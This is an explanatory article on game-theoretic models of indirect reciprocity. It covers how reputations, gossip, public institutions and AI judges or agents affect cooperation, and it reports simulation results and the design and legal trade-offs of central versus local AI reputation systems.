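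Image scoring is also a poor solution, because it still penalises people who refuse to help defectors. In Pires and Santos's version of the model, the benefit to the recipient (b) had to be several times what the donor gave up (c) before donations became as common as refusals, and cooperation stayed below 65 per cent.

### Why simple standing fails too

Simple standing looks much better than stern judging in the table. Under this rule, discriminators are in good standing 88 per cent of the time and a lone defector only 13 per cent, yet cooperation in the full model is close to zero. The figures in the table are for fixed strategies, and two problems arise when players can change their strategies.

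Unconditional cooperators gain from disagreement about reputations because they never refuse to cooperate, so there are no refusals for others to misunderstand. In a population of discriminators, a lone unconditional cooperator earns 0.02 less than the others when reputations are shared but 0.40 more when they are private. With private reputations, discriminators earn less than the unconditional cooperator even though they can tell who the defectors are.

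The second problem begins once defectors are common. Players who use simple standing approve of anyone who refuses to help a bad recipient, including a defector who would have refused anyone. Hilbe and colleagues found that defectors can therefore gain a good reputation by refusing to help other defectors. When defectors made up a third of the population, players who used simple standing thought well of them 31 per cent of the time. In a population entirely of defectors, the figure would be 50 per cent.

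Defectors can also clear their names this way with a shared record, but the few discriminators among them are then in good standing about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when opinions are private. Being a discriminator therefore brings a smaller advantage with private opinions. A discriminator also wastes help on the roughly half of defectors she mistakes for good people. By the same arithmetic, discriminators must make up 34 per cent of the population before they earn more than defectors, compared with 21 per cent when reputations are shared.

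In evolutionary simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, 50 players chose between unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and one of the leading eight strategies, with b = 5, c = 1 and a 5 per cent chance of misreading an act. In the long run, the population consisted of defectors 99.4 per cent of the time under simple standing and virtually always under stern judging.

### What gossip changes

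People who disagree about Ben can also talk about him. Pires and colleagues use a model of gossip from Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in which people adopt the opinions of others picked at random. Gossip lasts for a duration t, the number of rounds divided by the size of the population, and reduces disagreement to

q_d × e^(−t)

Opinions are fully private at t = 0 and approach a shared record as t grows. Each resolved disagreement about a person becomes an agreement, and half the time the agreement is that the person is good.

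A moderate amount of gossip is enough to make stern judging work in a population of discriminators. The figures below are again calculated from the published equations.

| Gossip, t | Disagreement that remains, e^(−t) | Discriminators held good | Lone defector held good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 78% | 22% |
| 1 | 37% | 94% | 7% |
| 2 | 14% | 97% | 4% |

Gossip brings people into agreement without correcting anyone directly. People copy mistaken opinions as readily as accurate ones, so the share who think well of Ben stays the same on average even as people come to agree about him. Reputations become more accurate only afterwards, because observers who agree about Ben also agree about what Ana's refusal meant.

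Real gossip may be less random than the copying in the model. If Carla talks only to people who already share her opinion of Ben, each circle becomes more united, but the circles still disagree. The model therefore probably overstates what the same amount of talk would achieve in a divided community.

### Remedies that leave opinions private

Hilbe and colleagues mainly diagnose the problem, though they suggest communication as a remedy. Their simulations also show that a more careful rule helps. The best of the leading eight was consistent standing, which gives the same verdicts as stern judging except when a bad donor meets a bad recipient. The donor then earns a good reputation by refusing under stern judging, but only by helping under consistent standing. Players used consistent standing 89 per cent of the time, but cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent, because populations recovered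 from each disagreement so slowly that new errors accumulated.

Another approach is to give reputations more than two levels. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), each observer keeps a score for everyone, from −5 to 5 in the main simulations. A good verdict adds 1, a bad verdict subtracts 1, and people with a score of at least 0 count as good. If Ana has a score of 4 with Carla and refuses to help Ben, her score drops to 3 and Carla still helps her, so the disagreement about Ben no longer spreads to Ana.

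Three of the leading eight, including consistent standing, then reached nearly 90 per cent cooperation, and stayed above 80 per cent when players misread one act in ten. A fourth went from no cooperation to a substantial level. Simple standing and stern judging still failed, because both approve when a bad donor refuses a bad recipient. Schmid and colleagues call such rules gullible. One of the three successful rules differs from simple standing only in that verdict. In the two-level simulations, changing the verdict raised the share of the population using the rule from 0.5 to 30 per cent, and with graded scores the share exceeded 80 per cent.

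To avoid gullibility, an observer must know what Ana's reputation was before she refused Ben, in addition to Ben's reputation and what she did. Schmid and colleagues also assume that everyone uses the same scale and cut-off, which a platform could arrange more easily than a village could.

Graded scores also have a drawback. A long scale protects good people from an occasional mistake, but it also protects someone who stops helping after years of good conduct, and others keep helping him until his score has fallen far enough. Cooperation was highest with a moderate number of levels. Adding a single level to the original two even cut the share of consistent standing from 89 to 46 per cent, before longer scales restored it. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds a related problem with fully continuous reputations. If an act changes a reputation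 only slightly, cooperation needs a larger benefit relative to its cost to remain stable.

Observers can also combine several observations of a person before they judge, a method Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) studied in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*. The University of Pennsylvania summarized this method in the title *A method of ‘look twice, forgive once’ can sustain social cooperation*.

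The equations above show how much this could help in a population of discriminators using stern judging. If observers saw two separate acts by each person and thought that person good when at least one act earned a good verdict, more than 99 per cent of discriminators would be in good standing, compared with 2 per cent for a lone defector. If both acts had to earn a good verdict, only 32 per cent of discriminators would be in good standing, while the defector would reach 46 per cent. The forgiveness therefore matters more than the extra information, which makes things worse when observers use it strictly.

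Tolerance also helps defectors once they are the majority. If observers look at two acts and forgive one, defectors in a population of defectors would think well of each other 62 per cent of the time under stern judging or simple standing, up from 50. The method looks better at preserving cooperation than at restoring it, although this calculation keeps strategies fixed and doesn't account for how players would adapt. In the full model, more information is not always better. Erica Moser, who wrote the news release about the research, reports that individuals did not typically evolve to use all the information available, even when it was free.

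Observers could also judge Ana by what she believed about Ben, an approach called empathy that Schmid and colleagues list among earlier proposals. If Carla used Ana's opinion of Ben instead of her own, their disagreement would not affect Carla's verdict, and stern judging would again leave 98 per cent of discriminators in good standing. But a defector could say he thought the recipient was bad, and observers would clear him 99 per cent of the time. He might be telling the truth, since Hilbe and colleagues model unconditional defectors as people who think badly of everyone.

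Some disagreement may also be tolerable if enough people always help. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, found that fewer rules sustain cooperation when opinions are private, but discriminators and unconditional cooperators can coexist stably. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, similar mixtures lasted a considerable time under three of the leading eight rules, but under two of those three, defectors could still invade by chance.

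These results rest mostly on simulations with particular error rates and a few competing strategies. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, published in October 2025, gives a complete list of the stable rules, but only for shared reputations.

### Which remedies could an AI judge supply?

Using the same chatbot would not be enough to make people agree. In the private version of the model by Pires and colleagues, everyone consults one language model and fully accepts its verdicts, but Llama's rule still fails. If Carla told the chatbot that Ben is good and Dan told it that he is bad, it would give them opposite verdicts on Ana even though it applied the same rule. An AI judge creates agreement only if it also supplies the same opinion of Ben to everyone, for instance from a common record or from a body that publishes its verdicts.

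Without a common record, an AI system could still help by passing on the reason for a refusal. Carla knows that Ana refused Ben but may not know why. If Ana has explained the refusal to her own assistant and allows Carla's assistant to obtain the explanation, Carla can decide whether to revise her opinion of Ben or forgive Ana for an honest mistake. Hilbe and colleagues recommend this kind of communication, but it brings back the problem of donors who lie about their reasons. An assistant could reduce that problem by checking the reason against Ben's past conduct, but only if it has independent evidence about him.

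Software can easily keep a graded score for every person, which human memory could not. Making the judgments that determine those scores is harder. Pires and colleagues' stories described the recipient's reputation but not the donor's, so they can't show whether a model would condemn a bad donor for refusing a bad recipient. A developer would have to test that case separately. Wei and colleagues gave their models the player's own reputation, but those models disapproved of nearly every refusal, including the justified ones that a good donor needs to be able to make.

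An AI judge could also check additional reports with less effort than a person can. Before giving an opinion of Ana, it could search for other occasions on which someone asked her for help and ignore one bad report among several good ones. This works only if the reports are independent. A system that read a second article about MacIsaac's namesake would have repeated the mistake with more confidence. The system should therefore first check that both reports are about the person it is judging, and the second report should come from a different source and concern a different act.

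## Should one central AI system do the judging, or many local ones?

A shared record would settle the dispute over Ana's refusal, because Carla and Dan would read the same entry about Ben. But if whoever keeps the record makes a mistake, everyone who reads it will see the same mistake.

"Centralised" can mean three things. A community has one record if everyone reads the same entry about each member, one model if a single AI system produces all the verdicts, and one authority if a single body decides which rule the verdicts follow. A system is often centralised in one of these senses but not in another. People who describe their quarrels to the same chatbot share a model but have no common record. A marketplace's star ratings form one record written by thousands of judges. A company might supply one model to fifty towns that each keep their own record and write their own instructions.

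The gain in cooperation comes mainly from having a common record. If people use the same model without one, they still hold private opinions, which become random under stern judging. A community can therefore ask for a common record without accepting a single model or authority.

### The case for a public record

In *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin model an institution that judges people and announces the result. Each of its Q members watches and judges one of Ana's acts, chosen at random. If a large enough share of the members approves, the institution announces that Ana is good. A strict institution requires every member to approve, and a tolerant one requires only one.

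In simulations with 50 players, b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation was always highest when the judging institution had more than one member, and two were usually enough. Strict institutions worked best with stern judging and simple standing, while tolerant ones worked best with image scoring and shunning. Shunning does very badly with a single judge, but with a tolerant institution of at least two members it produced as much cooperation as stern judging.

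Under image scoring with 1 per cent errors, a single judge leaves only 34 per cent of a population of discriminators in good standing, because bad reputations spread. A tolerant institution with two members leaves more than 99.9 per cent in good standing. If one member sees Ana refuse Ben, the other will probably see her help somebody, so bad reputations stop spreading. A lone defector judged by this institution is in good standing only 2 per cent of the time. These figures are calculated from the published equations, with fixed strategies.

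An AI judge gets this benefit only if the second opinion adds information. If a platform asks the same model about the same act twice and gets the same answer, the figure stays at 34 per cent. If two models judged the same act but made independent mistakes, it would be 67 per cent. The rest of the gain comes from looking at a different act.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues also ask why anyone would give up their own judgement to follow an institution. They introduce one follower into a population of discriminators who rely on private opinions, and let people copy whoever earns more. Under stern judging, following a strict institution tends to spread because the institution at first rates most people bad. Its first follower therefore rarely helps anyone, while about half the population still thinks well of her and so helps her. The first follower of a tolerant institution helps nearly everyone,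 but half of the others think badly of her anyway, so the practice spreads only if the benefit of help is about 50 times what the helper gives up.

Once everyone follows the institution's public record, a person who goes back to her own judgement does worse. She will sometimes refuse to cooperate with someone the record lists as good, and everyone else will then refuse to cooperate with her. A public record can therefore last without anyone enforcing it, even if a better one is available.

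### Paying for the judge and keeping it honest

The 2021 model assumes that the institution already exists and is honest. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, ask how much people would pay for it and what would keep it from selling good reputations. Under stern judging with private opinions, everyone ends up defecting and earns nothing, so the institution can take credit for everything people earn once it exists. With one member and a probability u of a wrong verdict, the most each person would rationally pay per round is

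T = (b − c)(1 − u)

With b = 5, c = 1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, this comes to 3.96. It is an upper limit because paying it would leave people no better off than without the institution.

Badly paid judges are easier to bribe. In the model, a corrupt member risks being exposed by an audit each round and losing the salary, so a member accepts any bribe larger than the salary multiplied by the chance of exposure. If 100 people each pay a tax of about 0.40 a round, a tenth of the maximum, the chance of exposure must be above 3.6 per cent per round. Otherwise, a defector who pays no tax and buys a good reputation every round earns more than the honest taxpayers. If they pay only a hundredth of the maximum, the chance must be above 27 per cent.

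An AI judge has no salary to lose, so the calculation applies to the company that runs it. Automated judgement is attractive partly because it is cheap to run, but a company that earns very little from its verdicts has almost nothing to lose if an audit shows that it sold some of them. Fines or the loss of other business would have to deter it instead.

Kessinger and Plotkin find that local records weaken a central one. Groups that already agree among themselves cooperate to some extent without a central record, so they will pay less for it, and the lower payment makes it easier to corrupt. By their equations, a population split into two equal groups that each keep a stern-judging record would pay at most 0.98 per person for a central record, a quarter of what a population with only private opinions would pay. The central record becomes more valuable if dealings between the groups bring larger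 gains than dealings within them.

### When everyone inherits the same mistake

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe Kyle Behm, whose job applications kept failing. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. When one algorithm makes every decision in a field, researchers call it a monoculture, after farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

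*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes an algorithm used by many organisations as a bottleneck, because a person it rates badly may lose many opportunities at once. Few organisations can afford to build their own systems, so many may end up using the same one without anyone planning it.

Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate this danger. If three people apply for two jobs, one of them will go without whether the firms use one algorithm or two. If we know nothing about the algorithms, each applicant has a one in three chance of being that person in either case. Even with a shared algorithm, the runner-up at the first firm may be the top candidate left for the second, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. They accept that more people would be hired under several algorithms if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but point out that this assumes more jobs.

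Reputations, however, work like the fixed score. Carla helps anyone she considers good, and one person's good reputation doesn't take a place from anyone else. The objection that Hedden and Raghavan reject for hiring is therefore much stronger for reputations.

Suppose ten communities each judge the same good people, with a 1 per cent chance of a wrong verdict. If they share one record, all ten refuse about 1 good person in 100. If they keep separate records and make independent mistakes, about 1 good person in 10 meets a refusal somewhere, but hardly anyone meets one everywhere. The number of refusals is the same. They do much more damage when they all fall on one person, who has nowhere else to go. (This leaves aside the additional refusals that arise when separate records disagree.)

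Separate records help only if their mistakes are independent. Ten communities that use the same model would share its biases about names, and ten models that read the same false article about MacIsaac would all condemn him. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani 2022) tested whether systems that share a component fail the same people. The results were mixed and depended significantly on how developers adapted the shared model to each task. A town that adapts a widely used model therefore can't assume that its errors are independent of other towns' errors, and would have to compare verdicts with them to find out.

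Sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can happen even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each firm on its own. Hedden and Raghavan find this kind of objection more convincing than the one about exclusion. Several different algorithms pool more information than one of similar quality, and a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over those it has little information about. In judging reputations, this tendency would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

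They also suggest combining the different algorithms into one system as a remedy. It is unclear whether this is practical in hiring. It may be easier for a platform that can buy verdicts from several vendors. The combined system would resemble an institution with several members, so a record would no longer depend on a single model.

Mistakes are easier to correct in a central record. If everyone consults the same record, a single correction reaches them all, which MacIsaac could not count on. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm's ranking rather than the interaction of many.

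A mistaken central record is hard to change. When people rely on their own opinions, a friend who knows that Ben is innocent can simply help him. With a central stern-judging record, she loses her own good reputation if she helps him, which discourages the people best placed to correct the error. Ben therefore needs a formal appeal. The same model would probably reach the same verdict from the same evidence, so a person or a different model should review the appeal, and Ben should be able to add evidence.

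### Who sets the rule

An authority that only announces judgements can still be very powerful. Kessinger and Plotkin give the example of the medieval Church, which could expel a king and leave the faithful to carry out the punishment. Their institution likewise publishes reputations but never fines or rewards anyone. Discriminators enforce its judgements by refusing to cooperate with people who have bad reputations, at no additional loss to themselves.

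Whoever sets the rule can therefore change how people treat one another by changing a single number. If d_BD, the probability that refusing to cooperate with a bad person is judged good, fell from 1 to 0, stern judging would become shunning. In a population of discriminators, the share in good standing would eventually fall from 98 to 34 per cent, although nobody had behaved any worse. Models from the same developer can differ widely on this number, so an operator might unintentionally change a community's rule by installing a new version.

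People could in principle leave one AI judge for another, but theory suggests that this would be hard. In a model by Kessinger and colleagues, people could switch between two groups that used the same rule, and the larger group usually grew until it had absorbed the smaller one. Members of the larger group agree with more of the people they meet, so they less often help someone who will not help them in return. The most widely used AI judge might come to dominate the market for the same reason, even if a smaller competitor made fewer mistakes.

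### How local systems come to differ

Pires and colleagues suggest that future work study populations with several models, and point out that locally applied, fine-tuned systems might disagree about the same person. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a community's past decisions about disputes. Because this changes the model's parameters, it could alter the judgement rule even if the community only wanted the model to learn its vocabulary. Pires and colleagues tested ready-made models, so the size of this effect has yet to be measured.

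When told to consider what they would have done in the donor's place, Phi-4 moved towards simple standing and Llama 3.1 8B moved towards shunning. If two towns gave this instruction to their systems, one using Phi-4 and the other Llama, their rules would move in different directions even though both towns thought they had asked for empathy. Wei and colleagues found that language models became more punitive when they received richer social information, so towns' rules could also differ because one town supplies more background than the other.

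Some of these differences may be desirable. A mutual aid group may want to excuse a member who refuses to help a known cheat, while a food bank may want its volunteers to help whoever is hungry. The differences become a problem when members of the two groups meet.

### Two communities with separate records

The model by Kessinger and colleagues can show what happens then. Suppose half the population belongs to a community whose record uses stern judging, and half to one whose record uses image scoring. Everyone is a discriminator, relies on their own community's record and deals equally often with members of both communities. A person's standing in each record is based on one recent act, usually a different act for each record.

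With an error rate of 1 per cent, the stern-judging community regards 98 per cent of its own members as good but only 72 per cent of the other community's. The image-scoring community regards 81 per cent of its own members and 83 per cent of outsiders as good. It rates outsiders slightly higher because image scoring counts every refusal as bad, and stern judges refuse slightly fewer people.

With b = 5 and c = 1, a member of the stern-judging community earns 3.65 per round and a member of the image-scoring community earns 2.96. Both would earn 3.88 if everyone used one stern-judging record. The image scorers still do much better than they would alone, when only 34 per cent of them would be in good standing. Their stern-judging neighbours help most people and so earn good reputations under image scoring, and these good reputations interrupt the spread of bad ones.

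The results change if the same act is judged in both records, under each record's own rule. For three pairs of communities, the table shows how many members of the other community the judging community regards as good under each arrangement. The judging community regards about 98 per cent of its own members as good in every case.

| Judging community | Other community | Records look at different acts | Records look at the same act |
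|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Image scoring | 72% | 91% |
| Stern judging | Stern judging | 47% | 50% |
| Simple standing | Simple standing | 95% | 96% |

These figures are calculated assuming fixed strategies. The figures for different acts use the equations of Kessinger and colleagues, which reproduce their reported 65, 47 and 90 per cent at their error rate of 2 per cent. For the last column, the equations are adapted so that both records are based on the same account of what happened but still contain separate errors in judging it.

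The row for two stern-judging communities is surprising because they use the same rule, yet think less of each other than stern judges think of image scorers. As with private opinions, a disagreement about Ben leads to a disagreement about Ana, and no later act removes it. Even if the two communities' records start out identical and always cover the same acts, they differ on 17 per cent of people after ten rounds and 43 per cent after fifty.

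At least under stern judging, therefore, using the same rule everywhere does not make up for keeping separate records. Simple standing works much better with separate records because a donor keeps her good reputation when she helps someone the other community considers bad. Kessinger and colleagues found the same contrast when strategies could change. As they divided the population into more groups, stern judging eventually failed to keep defectors out, while cooperation under simple standing changed little. Stern judging was more robust when people strongly preferred to deal with members of their own group.

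The arithmetic does not show which mixtures would last. In the mixed population, a lone unconditional cooperator would earn 3.50, more than the discriminators who rely on image scoring, so those discriminators would have a reason to start helping everyone. If their community's record covered the same acts as the neighbouring community's, this incentive would be smaller but would still exist.

### A common record of acts, with local verdicts

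One mixed design keeps a common record of what people did and lets each community judge those actions by its own rule. The food bank could count every act of help as good, while the mutual aid group could excuse people who refuse to help cheats. Each would keep control of its own rule, and both could correct false reports in the common record.

Credit bureaus and online marketplaces, which Radzvilavicius and colleagues cite as examples of public reputation systems, already divide the work in a similar way. A bureau publishes borrowers' reputations, and each lender decides how to act on them. A marketplace combines many buyers' opinions into one public score. The bureau's score and the buyers' ratings already contain judgements, so neither system is a pure record of acts.

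ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries of AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, separates the layers more explicitly. One of its registries stores feedback about agents, and anyone who reads the feedback can turn it into a score by their own method. But feedback is itself a client's opinion. If one client rates an agent badly for refusing a fraudulent request, a reader who would excuse the refusal needs to know what the request was. (Agents can also do without a registry, as in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where they rely on gossip.)

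An online forum might use the same AI moderator for every community but let each community write its own instructions for it. Each community would then set its own rules, but an error in how the model interprets sarcasm would still affect all of them.

As the table shows, a common record of acts does little to help two stern-judging communities. They also need to know what the donor knew. If the record includes Ben's reputation in Ana's community at the time he asked her for help, both communities can judge her decision by that reputation instead of by their current opinion of him. Each would then regard 98 per cent of the other's members as good, the same as with a single record.

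This is the idea of empathy again, but it is more practical because software can log what Ana's community's record displayed at the time, whereas Ana can lie about what she thought of Ben. A community could still protect its members by listing all outsiders as bad. Kessinger and Plotkin describe a rule of this kind as a "sinister" way of producing agreement within a divided population. A common record would at least make the practice visible, because people could compare outsiders' acts with their reputations.

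### What European law restricts

The European Union's AI Act limits how data about a person's behaviour in one setting can affect their treatment in another. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the resulting score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. It covers companies as well as public authorities.

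The Act probably allows a marketplace to restrict a seller for fraud on that marketplace. But the ban could well cover a landlord's AI system that rejected the same seller as a tenant because of the marketplace's score. A single record that followed people through their whole lives would be the most useful in the theory of indirect reciprocity, where everyone plays the same game with everyone else. It would also be the hardest to defend under the Act, which therefore favours separate records for separate purposes.

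The requirement of proportion may also limit which judgement rule an operator can use. Stern judging and shunning give Ana a bad reputation for helping Ben, who already has one, so others refuse to help her. An operator would have to explain why being kind to someone with a bad reputation justified that treatment, and evidence that the rule raises cooperation in a model might not persuade a court.

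## What changes when AI agents take part in the exchanges they judge?

An AI judge that only advises people or keeps their records learns about a person from reports. An AI agent that also gives and receives help learns directly from whether that person helps it, and it can refuse to help them later. People also form opinions of the agent, which affect how they judge anyone who helps it or turns it away. Researchers have studied mixed populations of people and agents mostly with equations, and all-agent groups by having language models play against one another.

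### One agent among people with private opinions

Pires and Santos add an artificial agent to a population of 100 players, who stand in for people and hold private opinions of one another. The players follow one of the three usual strategies and tend to copy whoever earns more. The agent never changes its strategy, and nobody copies it. In each exchange, a player meets the agent with probability τ and another player otherwise, so at τ = 0.1 one exchange in ten is with the agent. The agent could also represent thousands of copies of one system that share a reputation database.

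Players judge each other by the donor's action and the recipient's reputation, but they judge the agent by its action alone. Pires and Santos base this on *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) by Hidalgo and colleagues, which they cite as finding that people judge other people mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by what they do. If Ana refuses to help Ben, Carla may decide that Ana had a good reason, but if the agent refuses, Carla thinks worse of it whatever Ben has done. The players therefore always judge the agent by image scoring, though they may judge one another by any of the four rules.

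Without the agent, the punishment dilemma keeps cooperation close to zero under every rule except image scoring. An agent that discriminates can raise cooperation to high levels under all four rules. An agent that always helps reduces cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and rarely improves it under the other two. An agent that always refuses usually harms cooperation.

Pires and Santos find that occasional meetings with a discriminating agent are enough under image scoring and simple standing. Shunning and stern judging need more frequent meetings, and cooperation then jumps suddenly from almost nothing to almost everyone. Their equations show why, if we take the simple case in which only the agent discriminates. An unconditional cooperator gives up c in each exchange and gains b whenever the agent helps her but would have refused a defector. She earns more than a defector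 if

τ × b × (a_C − a_D) > c

where a_C is the probability that the agent thinks well of an unconditional cooperator and a_D the same probability for a defector. The table gives the lowest τ that satisfies this with b = 5, c = 1 and 1 per cent errors. The figures are calculated from the published equations.

| Rule for judging people | τ needed when nearly everyone defects | τ needed when nearly everyone cooperates |
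|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 21% | 21% |
| Simple standing | 34% | 21% |
| Shunning | 45% | 22% |
| Stern judging | 55% | 23% |

Under stern judging, the agent must take part in more than half of all exchanges to start cooperation, but taking part in fewer than a quarter is enough to sustain it. This difference is why the shift to cooperation is so sudden. When most people have bad reputations, someone who helps everybody is mostly helping people with bad reputations. Stern judging and shunning both condemn this, so the agent has difficulty identifying her as a cooperator. The problem disappears once most people have good reputations.

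In the full model some players also discriminate, so cooperation can start at lower values of τ than these. A larger benefit lowers the values too. Even so, someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a favour probably wouldn't deal with it often enough for cooperation to start. A marketplace where agents handle much of the routine trade might come closer.

### How the agent tells defectors from cooperators

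With private opinions and stern judging, people rate half of those following each strategy as good. The agent distinguishes between strategies better because it can judge people by how they treat it. The equations assume that the agent always rates itself as good, so a person who refuses to cooperate with it has refused a good recipient, and disagreement about the recipient's reputation cannot distort its judgement. If half of all exchanges are with the agent and nearly everyone defects, it rates 66 per cent of unconditional cooperators and 34 per cent of defectors as good.

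At this stage people think well of 55 per cent of defectors but only 45 per cent of unconditional cooperators. The agent refuses most of the people it meets, and they count each refusal against it. Under stern judging it is then wrong to help the agent and right to refuse it, so cooperators lose their good reputations by helping it. Pires and Santos report the same reversal in their full model. Cooperation can still start once the agent's help is worth more than what donors give up.

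When nearly everyone cooperates, the agent rarely refuses anyone and its reputation recovers. If it takes part in 60 per cent of exchanges, people think well of 92 per cent of unconditional cooperators but only 7 per cent of defectors, so they can now tell the two apart without a shared record or gossip.

More cooperation doesn't always mean more agreement. The agent reduces disagreement under simple standing and stern judging, hardly affects it under image scoring, and increases it under shunning. People who use shunning among themselves agree because they think badly of nearly everyone, and they start to disagree only when some people earn good reputations.

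Pires and Santos also tested what happens if people judge the agent by the same rule they use for each other. Under simple standing, cooperation rises further, because people now excuse the agent for refusing defectors. Under shunning, cooperation needs a larger benefit, because people condemn the agent for helping anyone they consider bad. Under stern judging, cooperation starts at a smaller benefit, but people's opinions of one another remain random. In general, the agent does more good when people judge it leniently.

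If people meet a discriminating agent often enough, most of them stop discriminating and help everyone, in effect leaving the agent to refuse defectors. The community then depends on the agent. In the example with stern judging, where the agent takes part in 60 per cent of exchanges, a lone defector among unconditional cooperators earns 2.05 while they earn 3.86. If the operator switches the agent off, nobody refuses the defector, who then earns 4.95 while the others earn 3.96.

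### What a shared record adds

In the earlier study *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2024) assumed a shared record and made the agents ordinary members of a population of 100. They set the benefit at only twice what the donor gives up, which is normally too little for cooperation to last. With four discriminating agents, cooperation became much more common under stern judging, simple standing and image scoring. When the benefit was only 1.1 times what the donor gives up, it took about 15 agents under stern judging and simple standing.

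A few agents can have such a large effect partly because players in this version can copy them. A player who discriminates may switch to copying a defector, but an agent never does, so players can always find discriminators to copy, even when discriminating is not the most rewarding strategy. When Pires and Santos stopped players from copying agents, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern, so part of it also comes from agents helping good people and refusing to help bad ones.

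Pires and Santos also tried agents whose reputation never changed. If everyone always considered the discriminating agents good, cooperation spread even under shunning, because people could always earn a good reputation by helping someone considered good. If everyone always considered the agents bad, a few of them still increased cooperation, but a larger number reduced it because they refused to help one another. Distrust of machines could therefore undo much of their benefit, although Pires and Santos warn against treating the result as an argument for uncritical trust.

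Agents that always refused to help destroyed whatever cooperation there was, even when there were few of them and the benefit of helping was large. Agents that always helped were exploited, and the players' own level of cooperation stayed about the same.

### Why it isn't enough for agents to be generous

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) reports a similar result for a five-player pot game without reputations. R is again the factor that multiplies the pot. A player gets back R/5 of what she pays in, so paying is worthwhile only if R is above 5, whatever the other four do.

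Agents that had to contribute every time didn't make the simulated players more generous. The pots were fuller, but each player still gained by keeping her money. In a second scenario, the players controlled how often the agents around them contributed. They made the agents contribute and kept their own money. Each simulation followed 1,024 players for 10,000 generations, with successful players leaving more copies of themselves.

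Only agents that imitated the player changed what she did. If a share ρ of her four partners are agents that do whatever she does, her decision to pay brings in 4ρ further contributions, and paying is worthwhile if

R > 5 / (1 + 4ρ)

When half the partners are agents, R need only exceed 1.67, and when all of them are, any R above 1 is enough. Hintze and Adami assume that the agents copy perfectly, but the result doesn't depend on this: if agents copied the wrong action one time in ten, the threshold with half the partners replaced would rise only to about 1.92. A more serious problem is that the model leaves out what the agents pay. Their owners may not want them to spend money because a stranger did.

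The imitating agents and Pires and Santos's discriminating agent share the advantage that their help depends on how the person behaves. An imitating agent reacts to what the person does in the same round, so it needs no judgement rule, but it must see or predict that choice. A discriminating agent can use reputation instead, which makes it more practical between strangers.

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) found that when payoffs only weakly influence whom players copy, AI agents that help everyone promote more cooperation than those that help selectively. The reverse is true when the influence is strong. Defectors exploit generous agents in both cases, but when the influence is weak, few players notice how well the defectors are doing.

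### Do real people react like the simulated ones?

The studies by Pires and Santos and by Hintze and Adami used simulations, not human subjects. The simulated players have access to others' earnings and copy the successful players. Real people may resent the agent, fail to notice what it is doing or cooperate out of habit. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) described user studies of how people assign reputations in mixed groups, but these were still in development.

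Experiments with other games give some support to the warning about generosity. *The art of compensation* (2022) describes an experiment in which people readily exploited benevolent AI in several classic games. In another experiment, groups of six had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Some groups included three AI agents chosen because they had avoided the loss before, but these mixed groups succeeded no more often than all-human groups. The people in them earned more on average, as one would expect if the agents contributed more than the people did.

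Some agents have increased cooperation in experiments. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public-goods game, some of them with bots that used only local information. Cooperation usually declines over time in these games, but the bots could stabilise and even increase it. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people cooperated more when an agent played on their behalf, though the improvement was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. These experiments show that agents can change how people cooperate, but they don't show whether agents do this by changing reputations.

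### Agents that gossip about each other

Researchers can test reputation directly when every player is a language model. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* introduces a system called ALIGN for a repeated donation game in which no pair meets twice. Each agent alternates between the roles of donor and recipient and is instructed to pursue its own long-term gain. Only the donor and recipient see what happens. The recipient then posts a message about the donor in one of five graded tones, and all later donors can read it.

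The judge is therefore always the one who was helped or refused. If Ana refuses to help Ben because he is a defector, Ben writes the report on her, much as MJ Rathbun wrote about Shambaugh. Readers have to weigh Ben's complaint against what others have said about him.

Cooperation can last if

γ ≥ c/b

where γ is how much the next round counts compared with the present one. This resembles Nowak and Sigmund's condition, but the chance that others know one's record is replaced by how much one cares about the future. The condition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, because it is also stable for everyone to refuse and ignore the gossip.

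Eight models played with and without gossip, five times each, with γ = 0.99. The table shows how often donors helped and groups the models as the paper does.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 73% |
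| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 69% |
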